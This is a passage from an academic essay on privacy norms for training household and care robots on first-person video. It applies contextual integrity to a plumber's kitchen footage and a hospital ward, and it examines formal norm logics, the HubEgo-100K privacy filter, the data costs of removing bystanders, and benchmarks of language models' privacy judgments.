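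The delay is easier to defend for two reasons. If the company turns out to have been too cautious, it can film another kitchen next year, but nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer also knows better than the father what the footage contains and how much each part of it helps, so it is more reasonable to expect the developer to argue for using the footage than to expect the father to argue against it.

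### Technology without a norm

Prégent's own objection is about technologies, such as civil aviation and the contraceptive pill, that change a context so much that its entrenched norms and values can no longer guide evaluators. Evaluators then borrow a norm from a different context, she argues, and the result depends on which context they choose. Nissenbaum compared web searches with searches in a library and concluded that search companies should keep searches strictly confidential. Newspapers and television are also public stores of knowledge, and comparing web searches with those would lead to a norm of open access instead. Even within the library, an evaluator could pick either the librarians' code of confidentiality or the rules of the USA Patriot Act, which gave the government access to borrowing records.

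This objection does not apply to much of the plumber's case. Prégent accepts that an evaluator can compare an old practice with a new one within the same context, as with paper and digital records in a library. The plumber with a camera is still a plumber in a client's kitchen, so the old norm of discretion still applies to him.

Training itself is harder to judge by existing norms, because no one has an inherited expectation about whether a robot may learn to grip a pipe from a stranger's repair. Comparing the robot to an apprentice watching or to a spy taking notes assumes the answer. An evaluator can still go straight to the second stage and weigh the reasons, as with any practice that no norm covers, but the verdict then rests entirely on those reasons rather than on the authority of entrenched norms.

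Prégent would add that a disruptive technology also unsettles the purposes, so evaluators can judge it only in retrospect. This is too pessimistic for decisions about training data. Household robots may one day change what people want from a home, but a company deciding what to collect this year can still ask what purposes homes now serve for the people in its footage.

### Expectations that companies make

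Companies create some new norms themselves. At the 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, Noah Apthorpe gave the name "context gaming" to organisations' attempts to shape people's expectations, or exploit the cues people use to read a situation, so that a questionable information flow looks acceptable. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the methods mentioned included dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Apthorpe's case studies were Discord's checks on users' ages and Meta's use of AI to personalise advertising.

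Companies have been fairly open about their influence on privacy expectations. Before the White House published its privacy principles in 2012, Google commented that new internet services drive "equally rapid shifts in consumer expectations". Nissenbaum objected in 2015 that if a company's business model defines the context, its services determine what privacy people expect, when people's expectations should shape the services.

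*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* argues that the theory, if courts adopted it, would systematically favour companies that want data. One reason is that each step departs only slightly from the norm that the previous step created. A home repair firm might first offer a discount to clients who let the plumber wear a camera. After a few years the camera becomes standard, and later the firm charges extra for a visit without it. A survey taken then might well find that people expect to be filmed.

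The best reply is that an expectation has authority only if it came about in the right way. A norm that a company produced to suit itself isn't based on experience of what home repair needs, and it doesn't reflect anyone's authentic commitments. Evaluators could measure expectations before a product launches and use the result as the benchmark, counting later changes only if people had a real alternative when they made them. Somebody would still have to judge which changes were legitimate, on grounds other than the norms themselves.

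Apthorpe suggested using data minimisation as a second check. Contextual integrity is good at catching breaches of social expectations, while minimisation is better at testing a company's claim that it needs the data. A company that evades one may therefore still fail the other. The repair firm could still evade both by making cameras normal and defining its purpose broadly enough.

### Resignation and pressure

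People may also go along with a practice without having been tricked into liking it. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 American high school students about the software their schools require. Most were comfortable sharing academic data for ordinary educational purposes, and many assumed that anything the school had adopted was safe, which the researchers call a "school halo effect". About half were uneasy about tools that track devices or monitor behaviour. Students often can't refuse the software, so Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider warn in their summary that some of the apparent acceptance may be compliance.

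Trust can have a similar effect. Brad Stenger and Yuanyuan Feng interviewed seven college athletes about wearable trackers and suggest that athletes who trust their coaches may justify, after the fact, data sharing they would otherwise see as a violation. Samples of seven and nineteen interviews are too small to establish how common either pattern is, but they show why a researcher should ask what would have happened to a person who said no.

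Valentini's condition of authenticity handles these cases well in principle. If a factory worker wears a head camera because she fears losing her job, her acceptance isn't a commitment that anyone else has to respect. The father might be in a milder version of her position. Because the house is his daughter's, he may not feel entitled to object to a man she has hired.

Pressure can make people accept an information flow they dislike, but it seldom makes them object to one they like. Context gaming also pushes mostly toward acceptance, since companies rarely campaign to make people more protective of their data. A developer should therefore be more suspicious of evidence that people accept footage of bystanders than of evidence that they reject it. The exception is a restrictive norm that serves someone powerful, such as silence about violence at home.

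### When people disagree

Prégent reports that Rule thought it next to impossible for reasonable observers to agree on which norm should prevail. Norms also differ between cultures. A discussion at the 2026 symposium used Korean and American expectations of dating apps to illustrate how badly one set of rules can fit different populations.

This isn't fatal to the premise, which needs a norm only where it claims a breach. Wearers and bystanders in the Chinese survey of camera glasses broadly agreed about where recording was least reasonable. People may likewise agree that a plumber shouldn't sell pictures of a client's medicine but disagree about pictures of the client's sink. There may be no norm to presume in favour of in the case of the sink, so the developer should consider the interests on each side.

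Disagreement between wearers and bystanders needs particular care because wearers are paid. If only the people who benefit from a practice find it appropriate, their approval doesn't establish a shared norm permitting it, and bystanders' objections alone don't establish one forbidding it. Those objections still matter as claims about bystanders' interests.

Where cultures differ, the norms of the place where the footage was recorded should take precedence, because bystanders relied on them. A company can't justify collecting video in a country with strict expectations by appealing to the looser expectations of the country where it trains the robot.

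### Other standards for the same footage

A developer might prefer a standard that doesn't depend on norms. MacCarthy (2024), in *Privacy Policy and Contextual Harm*, observes that two alternatives have an advantage in policy debates. Treating privacy as a human right draws on the human rights movement's established arguments, and treating it as the prevention of harm draws on the weighing of costs and benefits. Social theories such as Nissenbaum's have lacked an equally familiar framework, and MacCarthy tries to supply one with the idea of harm to a social context.

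*Individual rights and consent.* On this view, people have a claim over any recording of themselves, wherever it was made, and nobody should train on it without their permission. In *Contexts are Political*, Benthall and Haynes say that data protection laws that seem to rest on universal rights challenge the foundations of contextual integrity. The view is appealing because the father's claim doesn't depend on what his neighbours think. But it is hard to decide what his claim covers, since a right over every image that shows any part of him would be far too strong.

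*Harm to identifiable people.* Under this standard, footage is acceptable if nobody in it suffers as a result. It is the easiest standard to explain to an engineer, and it directs effort towards real dangers such as blackmail or a stalker finding an address. It has trouble accounting for wrongs that do no lasting harm. If an annotator watches the family argument and soon forgets it, nobody is worse off, but the family would have good reason to be angry.

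The standard of *overall benefit* counts everyone's interests, including those of people who will never appear in a recording. It is most persuasive when the beneficiaries are disabled or old. A robot that could fetch, lift and clean might let someone stay at home who would otherwise have to move out, and some people might find a machine in the bathroom less intrusive than a stranger. The father could be among them. But the benefit has to come from the footage in question, which rules out the label on his medicine. Developers can also pursue benefits with restraint. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe work by Thalia Viranda and colleagues, who are exploring an AI voice assistant for the care of older people at home and have deliberately limited how far it adapts to each person, to lower the privacy risk.

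Data minimisation permits only data that are necessary for a stated purpose. This standard fits engineering practice well because a developer can remove some data from the training set and see whether the robot gets worse.

These standards lead to much the same conclusion about the plumber's footage. A second example is a nurse who wears a head camera on a hospital ward, with the hospital's approval. Before any footage leaves the building, software removes faces, names and sound. The remaining footage shows gloved hands turning a patient in bed, a dressing on a wound, and an arm with a drip in it. Nobody has asked the patients. A company wants the footage for a robot that would help nurses move people who can't move themselves.

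| Standard | The plumber's upload | Faceless footage from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and consent | Wrong unless the client and her father agree | Wrong on a strict view; on a looser one, the footage no longer concerns any particular patient |
| Harm to identifiable people | Wrong for the face, the label and the argument | Acceptable if nobody can identify the patients again |
| Overall benefit | Keep the pipe and drop the rest | Strongly in favour, unless patients start to avoid care |
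| Data minimisation | Keep the pipe and drop the rest | Acceptable for a robot that handles patients |
| Contextual integrity | A departure, perhaps justified for the pipe but not for the rest | A departure, justified for some recipients and purposes only |

Every standard gives a developer reason to remove the father, his medicine and the argument from the kitchen recording, so the developer can cut them without first settling the theory of privacy. Consent is the strictest standard because it may also rule out footage of the client's sink.

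The answers differ in the case of the ward. If the software works, there is little to object to under the standard of harm to identifiable people. But it may not work as well as it seems to. The EgoPrivacy tests showed that models can learn to match clips filmed in the same place, and knowing the ward greatly narrows down the possible patients. The benefits are large, and the images of bodies are necessary because a robot can't learn to turn patients from footage that doesn't show bodies.

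Under contextual integrity, the flow of information has still changed. Patients let nurses see their wounds in confidence and for their treatment, but the footage goes to a company for a product. A defender of the company could answer that a clip with no identifiable subject isn't personal information, so the theory doesn't apply. That argument is fair for a clip of gloved hands rolling a bandage, but less convincing for a picture of a wound that the patient would recognise.

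At the second stage, there is a good defence of the robot, because moving patients safely is one of a hospital's purposes. That defence fails if the company publishes the clips under an open licence or uses them to train a warehouse robot. None of the rival standards draws this line as readily, since the patients are just as unidentifiable in a warehouse company's files. MacCarthy's idea of harm to a social context helps explain why the line could matter, since patients who come to see the ward as a place where companies gather material may be put off seeking care. Whether faceless footage would have that effect is an empirical question, and contextual integrity's objection to the warehouse robot is much weaker if patients don't mind.

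### How strong the constraint is

A norm could constrain a developer as an absolute bar on using footage, whatever the benefit. It could be a presumption against using footage until someone gives a good enough reason. Or it could be one consideration that the developer weighs with others.

The difference between a presumption and a consideration matters when little is known. Suppose the company can't say whether the ward footage will improve its robot. Under a presumption, it has to find out first, perhaps with volunteers playing the patients. If privacy is only a consideration, the company may go ahead on a reasonable guess that the benefits will outweigh the loss of privacy.

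Entrenched norms can't support an absolute bar by themselves, because they change, they are sometimes unjust, and Nissenbaum has never treated them as final. Arguments from rights and dignity do support one, but only in a few cases, such as footage of an identifiable patient using a bedpan. The critique in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* also suggests that its defenders might accept a few universal prohibitions, because a fixed rule is harder to weaken than a norm.

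Sophia Wushanley's proposal to weigh privacy openly against other goods points towards the weakest constraint. Her example is a doctor deciding whether to tell the public health authorities, or people who may have been exposed, that a patient has a disease. Privacy is at stake, but so are safety, justice and liberty. A follower of Nissenbaum can correctly reply that the second stage already admits all these goods, but the two sides would still disagree about who bears the burden of proof when there is little evidence.

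Nissenbaum's wording has varied. In 2007 she wrote that a threat to the ends of a context must "weigh heavily" against a new practice, which sounds like a weighty consideration rather than a presumption. In 2019 she wrote that the theory "presumptively favors" entrenched norms. For the plumber's upload, the presumption is the better reading, because the family relied on the norm, and the company can't undo publication and is in the best position to produce the evidence. These reasons hold even if the norm's accumulated wisdom is modest. They also hold for the ward, where confidentiality is much older and its purpose is better understood.

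The reasons for deferring to prevailing norms don't apply to every kind of learning. When a model learns only a skill from footage that the company obtained properly, no established norm forbids it and nobody was relying on it not to happen. People's opinions of such training are then one consideration among others. Premise 3 is sound for what developers collect, buy and publish from settings with established norms, and for facts about bystanders that a model retains. It gives much less support to restricting learning itself.

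### The developer's duty and the agent's disposition

A norm of discretion can apply both to which footage a robot's developer ought to select and to how the finished agent ought to behave, such as not telling visitors what is in the medicine cabinet.

A company can meet one requirement without meeting the other. It could train a robot entirely on paid actors in a mock kitchen and still sell a machine that tells the neighbours about its owner's prescriptions. Another company could train on a recording that violated the father's privacy and produce a robot that never reveals anything about anyone. That robot's behaviour would protect the people it works for, but annotators would still have seen the father, and copies of the recording would still be on other people's computers.

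The reasons for deference also differ. The duty about footage rests on what the father and the client relied on when the plumber came in, while the disposition rests on what the robot's future household will rely on, perhaps in another country and decade. A robot trained on video from Indian kitchens and sold in Germany should follow the German household's expectations about what it repeats, but its developer remains answerable to the Indian households for the footage.

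Strictly speaking, only the developer can have a duty. Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider note that contextual integrity still needs an account of systems such as language models, which influence social life without being subjects. Until it has one, it is safer to treat a robot's discretion as something its makers are responsible for building in.

Giving an agent such a disposition has its own risk. In a paper that Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Armen Khatchatourov objects to software that infers which context people are in and switches its rules accordingly, without their knowledge or participation. For example, a robot might reclassify the kitchen as a workplace when the plumber arrives and start sharing video with the plumber's employer. It might follow workplace norms perfectly, but the family never agreed that their kitchen had become a workplace.

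For the same reason, keeping an agent ignorant is a poor substitute for teaching it discretion. A robot that helps the father has to recognise his tablets and may need to notice that he has missed a dose. Families expect a human carer to use medical knowledge for the patient, to tell the doctor when it matters, and not to discuss the patient's health with the plumber. A developer can meet its duty to the people in the footage by leaving their details out, but it still has to build an agent that can be trusted with the details of the people it lives with.

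## Writing privacy norms as rules for training data

Premise 4 is that we can hold agents and their makers to the norms. To do that, we need norms stated precisely enough for a person or a program to apply them to a clip. Computer scientists have been writing flow norms in this form for twenty years, mostly for hospitals and banks. Companies that build video datasets also write rules about what to keep and what to cut, but these look very different.

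### A logic of permitted and forbidden messages

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated part of Nissenbaum's theory into formal logic, with Nissenbaum as one of the team. They used temporal logic, in which a formula about a message can refer to events before and after it. Transmission principles often need this, since consent has to come before a disclosure but notice may come later. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, restate the central formula in essentially this form:

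σ ⊨ □ ∀*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*. send(*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*) ⊃ (⋁ᵢ φᵢ⁺) ∧ (⋀ⱼ φⱼ⁻)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | A trace: the record of who sent what to whom, in order |
| ⊨ | The record on the left satisfies the condition on the right |
| □ | Always, at every point in the record |
| ∀*p*₁, *p*₂, *m* | For every sender *p*₁, recipient *p*₂ and message *m* |
| send(*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*) | *p*₁ sends *m* to *p*₂ |
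| ⊃ | If the part before is true, the part after must be true as well |
| ⋁ᵢ φᵢ⁺ | The message satisfies at least one of the permitting norms, numbered by *i* |
| ∧ | And |
| ⋀ⱼ φⱼ⁻ | The message satisfies every one of the forbidding norms, numbered by *j* |

Whenever anyone sends a message, at least one norm must permit it and no norm may forbid it. A permitting norm lets information pass if a condition holds, and a forbidding norm blocks it unless a condition holds.

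Each norm has two parts. The first, θ, describes the roles of the sender, recipient and subject and the type of information. The second, ψ, is a condition on past or future events, such as earlier consent or later confidentiality. A permitting norm has the form θ ∧ ψ, which a message satisfies only if it fits the description and meets the condition. A forbidding norm has the form θ ⊃ ψ, which any message that doesn't fit the description automatically satisfies. For example, a forbidding norm about psychotherapy notes never blocks a message about a broken arm.

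### One norm from the plumber's kitchen

Suppose the norm in the client's kitchen is that a tradesperson may pass on a private matter about someone in the household only if that person has already agreed. This is a forbidding norm, and a first draft might be:

∀*q*. inrole(*p*₁, tradespersonFor(*q*)) ∧ tagged(*m*, *q*, private-matter) ⊃ ◆ consents(*q*, *p*₁, *p*₂, private-matter)

Here *q* is any person. *Inrole* means the sender is working as a tradesperson for *q*'s household, and *tagged* means the message contains a private matter about *q*. The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time", and *consents* means *q* agrees to *p*₁ sending *p*₂ information of that type. The rule is invented, but its vocabulary follows Datta, Blocki and colleagues. Their paper *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* describes a later version of the logic.

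The draft rule fails if the plumber uploads his recording in the evening. He is no longer working for the household then, so the first condition is false and the rule doesn't apply. Putting ◆ in front of *inrole* fixes this, because the condition then requires only that he worked there at some point. Any plumber would know to stay discreet after the visit, but a program applies only the rule as written.

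Now add one permitting norm, that a tradesperson may tell his firm what it needs to know about a repair. The corrected rules give these results:

| Message | Does a norm permit it? | Does it satisfy the forbidding norm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plumber tells his firm that the pipe was corroded | Yes | Yes, because the pipe is not a private matter | Allowed |
| He uploads footage of the father's medicine | No | No, because the father never agreed | Violation |
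| He uploads a clip of only his own hands and the pipe | No | Yes | Violation |

The formula rejects the clip of the pipe because every message needs a norm that permits it, and nobody has written one for this clip. That is surprising, since there is no good evidence that anyone minds such a clip. In Nissenbaum's own test, a practice that no norm covers goes on to a second stage, where an evaluator weighs the reasons for it, but the logic has no such stage. PrivaCI's slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* describe the logic as formalising only the descriptive component of the theory. Someone could add a norm that permits the clip, but they would have to decide on other grounds that the clip is acceptable.

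### Lessons from two privacy laws

The logic works well for rules already written in detail. DeYoung and colleagues used an extended version of it to formalise most of the privacy provisions of two American laws, HIPAA for health records and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) for financial ones. They left out provisions with no operational content, such as a GLBA section that requires agencies to set "appropriate standards" for security.

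The 2006 logic had to be extended in two ways that rules for footage would also require. It did not account for the purpose of a disclosure, and it recorded the order of events but not the time between them, so it could not express a rule that a data company must delete raw footage within 30 days.

DeYoung and colleagues also had to allow a rule to refer to itself. Under GLBA, a company that receives customer data from a bank may generally pass it to an outsider only if the bank could lawfully have sent it to that outsider directly. A similar rule for training data would let a data company pass on the plumber's footage only to someone the plumber could properly have sent it to himself. The same limit would apply each time the footage was resold. HubEgo-100K's open licence contains no such limit.

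The rules in the two laws were already written down, but somebody would have to collect the norms of home repair. *Crowdsourcing Verifiable Contextual Integrity Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong et al., 2016) proposes gathering the majority's norms from the public and encoding them as rules that a program can check. A vignette survey about plumbers could supply the data. But a bare majority is weak evidence of a shared norm, and a rule based on one could leave out the people with the most to lose.

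*The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a design for software that stops data leaks, includes a useful check on such rules. Experts list data flows that the software must allow and flows that it must block, separately from the rules it enforces. For instance, a student should be able to send herself her own records. In the kitchen, the test cases might be that the father can get a copy of his own footage, that the plumber can report a bruised child, and that the label on the medicine never reaches a public dataset. If the rules give the wrong result in any of these cases, they don't express the norm correctly.

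### What the formula takes for granted

Datta and colleagues assume that the sender tags each message with the types of information it carries and the people it concerns. A hospital record comes close to this because its fields are named, but an hour of video has no fields, and the plumber who sends it has probably not noticed much of what it shows. Some types of information also include others. Medications are part of a medical history, so a rule about medical histories covers a pill bottle, but only if someone or something has recognised the bottle as medication.

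Roles are also hard to identify. A program cannot tell from the picture that the man at the back of the kitchen is the client's father and not a workmate of the plumber's who agreed to be filmed. The plumber is both a tradesman and a paid data collector. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish between belonging to a role and acting in it, but it is hard to say which role the plumber is acting in when he turns his head towards the counter.

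The formula also needs a recognised context. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that the 2006 model assumes explicit norms, well-known contexts and definite roles, which social networks lack. Home repair is an easier case because it is an old practice with a familiar norm, but one recording can also capture family life and healthcare.

Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Michael Tschantz have worked on a more flexible model. A project summary, CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019), describes how they put a layer of interpretation between the norms and the state of the system to accommodate disagreement about that state. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2023) reported progress on enforcing norms and on explaining how a context's purpose makes them legitimate. More work was still needed on how contexts form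 and what determines their purposes.

Missing facts are easier to handle than unclear contexts. In the logic that Datta and colleagues describe, each basic statement can be true, false or unknown. An audit program called *reduce* checks as much of a policy as the available records can settle and returns the remaining conditions as a shorter formula. Applied to the plumber's upload, it might work as follows:

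1. The app's log shows that the plumber sent a file to the data company.
2. The repair firm's diary shows that he had worked at that address.
3. An object detector, or a person, tags a medicine bottle in the clip.
4. No record shows whether the owner of the medicine agreed, so *reduce* returns that condition as an open question.

A reviewer could then settle the matter by calling the client. The company could also run the program on a proposed upload before accepting it. The program would return a yes, a no, or a list of facts to find out.

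Some conditions will always need a person to judge them. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, and no database records that suspicion. Datta and colleagues leave beliefs and purposes to human auditors for this reason. By contrast, a company could record consent but usually doesn't. The VACCINE paper notes that a rule about past permission works only if the system explicitly stores the relevant history.

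The central formula applies only to sending information. If training takes place on the plumber's phone and no footage leaves it, a rule about messages may not apply. The later logic can also cover *uses* of information, so someone could write a rule that directly forbids training on the father's image, though no survey has yet found a norm that supports such a rule.

### HubEgo-100K's filter, step by step

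Dataset builders start from the picture instead. Amirian and colleagues describe the privacy stage of HubEgo-100K in enough detail to compare it with the formula:

1. Review models inspect one frame every 2 to 6 seconds. They flag children, other people's faces, and private text on things like documents, screens, cards and licence plates.
2. The software cuts any frame in which a model flags a child. It also cuts stretches in which the models flag a face or private text in at least two sampled frames in a row. Both kinds of cut include a five-second margin.
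3. If only one frame in a segment has a flagged face or text, the software withholds the whole segment.
4. Hub Labs also drops recordings in which faces fill much of the picture, episodes in which a later model notices a minor, and tasks that consist of caring for another person.
5. It removes the sound, the location, the device identifiers and the wearer's identity, and gives each wearer a code.

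A face that appears in one sampled frame therefore leads to more lost footage than a face that appears in two. This is probably deliberate, since it is hard to tell from a single flag when the person came and went.

The wearers agreed that developers may use their recordings to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems. The datasheet, a standard questionnaire that accompanies the dataset, includes questions about whether the people concerned knew about the collection and consented to it, and both answers mention only the wearers.

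### The chance of missing a face

Sampling limits how well the filter can work. If a face stays in view for *d* seconds and the models inspect one frame every *s* seconds, the chance that at least one inspected frame contains the face is *d*/*s*, or 1 if *d* is larger than *s*. This assumes that the face appears at a time unrelated to the sampling schedule.

| Time in view | One frame every 2 seconds | One frame every 4 seconds | One frame every 6 seconds |
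|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 6 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the father crosses the kitchen in one second and the models process one frame every four seconds, he will appear in a processed frame only one time in four. A detector that recognised 90% of the faces in those frames would then catch him only 22.5% of the time. The published video runs at 30 frames per second, so anyone who downloads it could have 30 frames of him to choose from.

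Other stages will catch some of what the sampling misses, because a model also processes each episode to describe it. But an earlier stage already inspects one frame per second to see whether the wearer's hands are visible, and a simple improvement would be to check those frames for faces too. The models would then have at least one chance to detect every face that stays in view for a second or more.

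Amirian and colleagues report no miss rate for the filter, and Hub Labs has not released the software. Anyone can still check the filter's results by downloading a sample of the video and counting the faces left in it.

The medicine on the counter poses a different risk. It may stay in view for minutes, so the models will certainly sample it. The outcome depends on whether they treat a pharmacy label as private text.

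### What the filter leaves out

| Parameter | What matters under the kitchen norm | What HubEgo-100K's process takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the person belongs to the client's household | Whether the person is a child, or shows a face and is not the wearer |
| Sender | Whether the wearer was working in someone else's home | Nothing |
| Recipient | Who gets the footage | Nothing, although an access form asks for a name, organisation and country |
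| Information type | Any private matter, including an illness or a quarrel | Faces, private text, sound, location and care tasks |
| Transmission principle | The agreement of the person concerned | The agreement of the wearer |

The access form also has a question about intended use, but approval is automatic whatever the answer. In the logic's terms, Hub Labs has a set of forbidding norms that depend only on the recording's content, and one permission that lets everything else go to anyone for any purpose.

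This kind of filter will sometimes remove too much, such as the face of a workmate who was happy to appear. It will also keep revealing details that contain no faces or words, such as a hospital bed in the living room. The dataset includes 415 hours from salons, barbers and nail studios, where workers handle customers' hair or hands, so the rule against care tasks evidently doesn't exclude this kind of work.

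The catalogue gives each clip one of eleven setting types, which is a start towards recording the context. But a tailor's own sewing table and a client's kitchen can both count as trades done in homes, which the dataset classes as workplaces. The setting type therefore doesn't separate the wearer's home from a client's, the distinction that matters most to the client. The count of environments also doesn't show how many clients' homes were filmed. It treats all of one wearer's sites of the same type as a single environment, so a plumber who films in twenty clients' homes may add only one to the count.

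These gaps would be easy to fill during recording but are hard to fill afterwards. The app already records which job the wearer is doing. It could also prompt the wearer to enter whose home it is, whether anyone else is there and whether they have agreed. The plumber has a financial reason to give the convenient answer, so the company would need to check with some of the clients by phone.

Even so, a cruder filter has an advantage because it doesn't depend on interpreting the situation correctly. A program that wrongly classified the father as having consented would release a face that HubEgo-100K's filter might have cut. Contextual rules are safer as an addition to such filters than as a replacement.

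### Blurring and Ego4D's procedures

Some developers blur faces instead of cutting footage. EgoBlur, a tool from Meta, finds and blurs faces and licence plates in first-person video. This keeps the clip whole and still shows how the person moves, which could help a robot learn to step out of the way. It also leaves the person's build, clothes, walk and surroundings visible. Trained models are good at matching clips from the same place, so blurring a person's face does not hide them very well if their kitchen is recognisable.

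The universities that collected Ego4D generally called for recording either in a controlled environment where all participants had given informed consent, or in a public place with faces and other identifying details blurred. Camera wearers could also review their own video and remove parts of it.

These standards amount to two permitting norms with different conditions. The plumber's upload satisfies neither, because a client's kitchen is not a public place and nobody there agreed. Ego4D is evidence that people can apply such a rule to thousands of hours of video. But its collectors were research teams that answered to ethics committees, and a company with twelve thousand wearers would have to do much more of this work through its app.

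### What removing bystanders would cost

A complete ban on training with first-person video would sacrifice substantial gains in robot performance. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) added 45,900 hours of first-person human video to 14,600 hours of robot data. The average success rate on 20 real-world tasks that the robot attempted without further training rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. In a separate test with a different tablecloth and lighting, robots succeeded 67.5% of the time after pretraining on first-person video and 2.5% of the time without it.

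The cost of losing *some* footage is much smaller. In the HumanScale experiments, Ma and colleagues found that error on unfamiliar tasks falls with the logarithm of the number of hours. Their figures at 100 and 5,000 hours imply a slope *b* of about 0.00077, from which one can estimate what a filter would cost a developer who starts with 5,000 hours:

| Share of footage removed | Predicted error | Increase |
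|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0204 | |
| 10% | 0.0205 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.0209 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.0222 | 8.7% |

Even the last figure is better than the 0.0254 that the same team measured after pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data. Cutting out one bystander removes far less than 10% of a recording. If HubEgo-100K's margin applies both before and after the flagged frames, cutting around two frames four seconds apart removes 14 seconds, or 0.4% of an hour-long recording.

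The estimate assumes that the lost footage resembles the rest, which may be wrong. The Open-HumanWAM experiments found that performance improved faster when the range of tasks and scenes grew along with the hours. A rule that excluded clients' homes altogether could therefore cost more than the table suggests, while one that cut the father and kept the sink would preserve the variety. (The evidence on variety is mixed, so this is uncertain.)

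Developers already discard large amounts of video for reasons other than privacy. Open-HumanWAM started with 104,289 hours and kept 50,000, partly by dropping footage with poorly visible hands, unstable motion or long idle periods. A developer who accepts that loss has a weak case against also removing the seconds in which someone walks past.

Filtering can even improve the trained model. Amirian and colleagues (*Ego Guidance*, 2026) trained a robot model on 230 hours of robot data together with first-person video from Ego4D, and tested it on simulated tasks under changed conditions. They started with 3,976 hours of raw video, kept the clips with a steady camera (about 1,893 hours), and then kept only those with a clearly visible hand (975 hours). Adding the raw video made the model worse than training on robot data alone, while adding the 975 hours made it better in the later stages of fine-tuning.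 The steadiness filter alone helped little if at all. The differences were small, about one or two percentage points.

So a developer can discard three-quarters of a first-person dataset and get better results, but the experiment didn't test whether the model needed footage of bystanders. A steady clip of someone chopping onions passes both filters even if their family is in view. The filters may have removed many bystanders by accident, since people who look up to talk to someone tend to move the camera and leave their hands out of the frame, but the researchers didn't count how many bystanders were removed.

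A direct test would need three versions of the same dataset: one complete, one without the footage that shows bystanders, and one with the same amount of footage removed at random. Comparing the last two would separate the value of seeing other people from the value of having more video. No one seems to have made this comparison, although any laboratory that can run these experiments could.

In the same work, the best model that learned to predict features of a future image, such as a summary of its contents, succeeded 76.2% of the time. One that predicted a compressed version designed for rebuilding the picture succeeded 60.0% of the time. The finished robot also runs without the part that makes the predictions. A developer may therefore lose nothing by training a model to learn less about exactly how a kitchen looks, though the researchers didn't test whether such a model also retains less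 about the people in it.

### Agents that need to see people

Other people are mostly obstacles to a robot that mends pipes, but it still has to notice them, and footage without people can't teach it what to do when someone steps in front of it. Only about six minutes of HubEgo-100K's 10,124 hours are labelled as human interaction and handing things over. This is partly because the dataset is about manual work, but a developer who wanted a robot to pass someone a cup would need other data.

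Social robots and care robots need much more personal detail. A companion robot has to read faces and follow speech, so a filter that removes both takes away what it is supposed to learn. A robot that turns patients in bed has to see bodies, but it could still learn from recordings with blurred faces.

These agents need footage of people, but those people don't have to be bystanders. A company can pay volunteers to hand each other cups, argue at a kitchen table or lie in a hospital bed, and tell them what the recording is for. This costs more per hour than collecting whatever a plumber's camera happens to record, and people who know about the camera may behave less naturally. But most of the training can still use filtered video of hands at work, with the consented recordings kept for skills that agents can learn only from footage of people.

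Children are the hardest case because a household robot must be safe around them, but they can't give informed consent. A parent could agree to a supervised session with a toddler and a robot arm, and could stop it at any point. The parent of a child who wanders into the plumber's shot can do neither, so HubEgo-100K's rule of cutting every flagged frame of a child is right even for a developer who badly needs footage of children.

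## Training models to judge information flows

A written rule fails in cases its author didn't foresee, as the draft rule about tradespeople failed when the plumber uploaded his footage after work. People handle such cases without a rulebook. An apprentice learns what to keep quiet about mostly from how others react. A model might similarly learn from many examples of people's judgments. Developers could use such a model to sort footage before a robot trains on it, or build it into the robot to control what the robot records and repeats.

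### How far untrained models agree with people

Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, asked ten language models how a household robot should handle private moments. They wrote 50 short scripts based on contextual integrity, varying who was at home, which room they were in, and whether the robot captured a conversation, a document, a screen or someone undressed. Each of 450 Americans read three scripts, so 27 people judged each one. They answered as if they were the people in the script, rating how sensitive the moment was and choosing how the robot should behave, such as whether it should announce that it had collected data and how long to keep that data. The models answered the same questions.

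On questions with two options, nine of the ten models matched about 86–87% of the participants' answers. Six models chose the more private option every time, and they matched 86.8% of the answers only because participants chose that option 86.8% of the time. Sullivan and colleagues also report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Those six models scored 0.464, the score for answering "private" to every question. On questions with three or more options, the ten models scored between 0.137 and 0.286.

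Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the participants, since a model's single answer can't match all 27 people when they disagree. All ten models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The models improved most when they saw a participant's answers to one script before predicting the same person's answers to the other two. Macro F1 rose by about 20 points (on a scale of 100) for questions with two options and 22 points for the rest. But the best model overall, Grok 3, repeated all the answers from the example in 42% of cases. It also overcorrected at times, becoming too lax about one scene because the participant had been relaxed about another. A model can learn one person's preferences this way, but it may learn little about norms.

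Models do much better when someone tells them the norm. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, reversed the relevant rules in 57 cases where a model had behaved correctly under a household's written rules. The models still passed in 56 of them, so they were not just falling back on what households usually want. It is harder to find out what the norm is when nobody has written it down.

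### Prompting a model to identify the flow

The cheapest method changes only a model's instructions. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which puts three steps into one prompt:

1. List every information flow in the planned action, with its sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle.
2. Decide whether to allow or withhold each one, and give a reason.
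3. Apply any extra guidelines, such as keeping phone numbers private.

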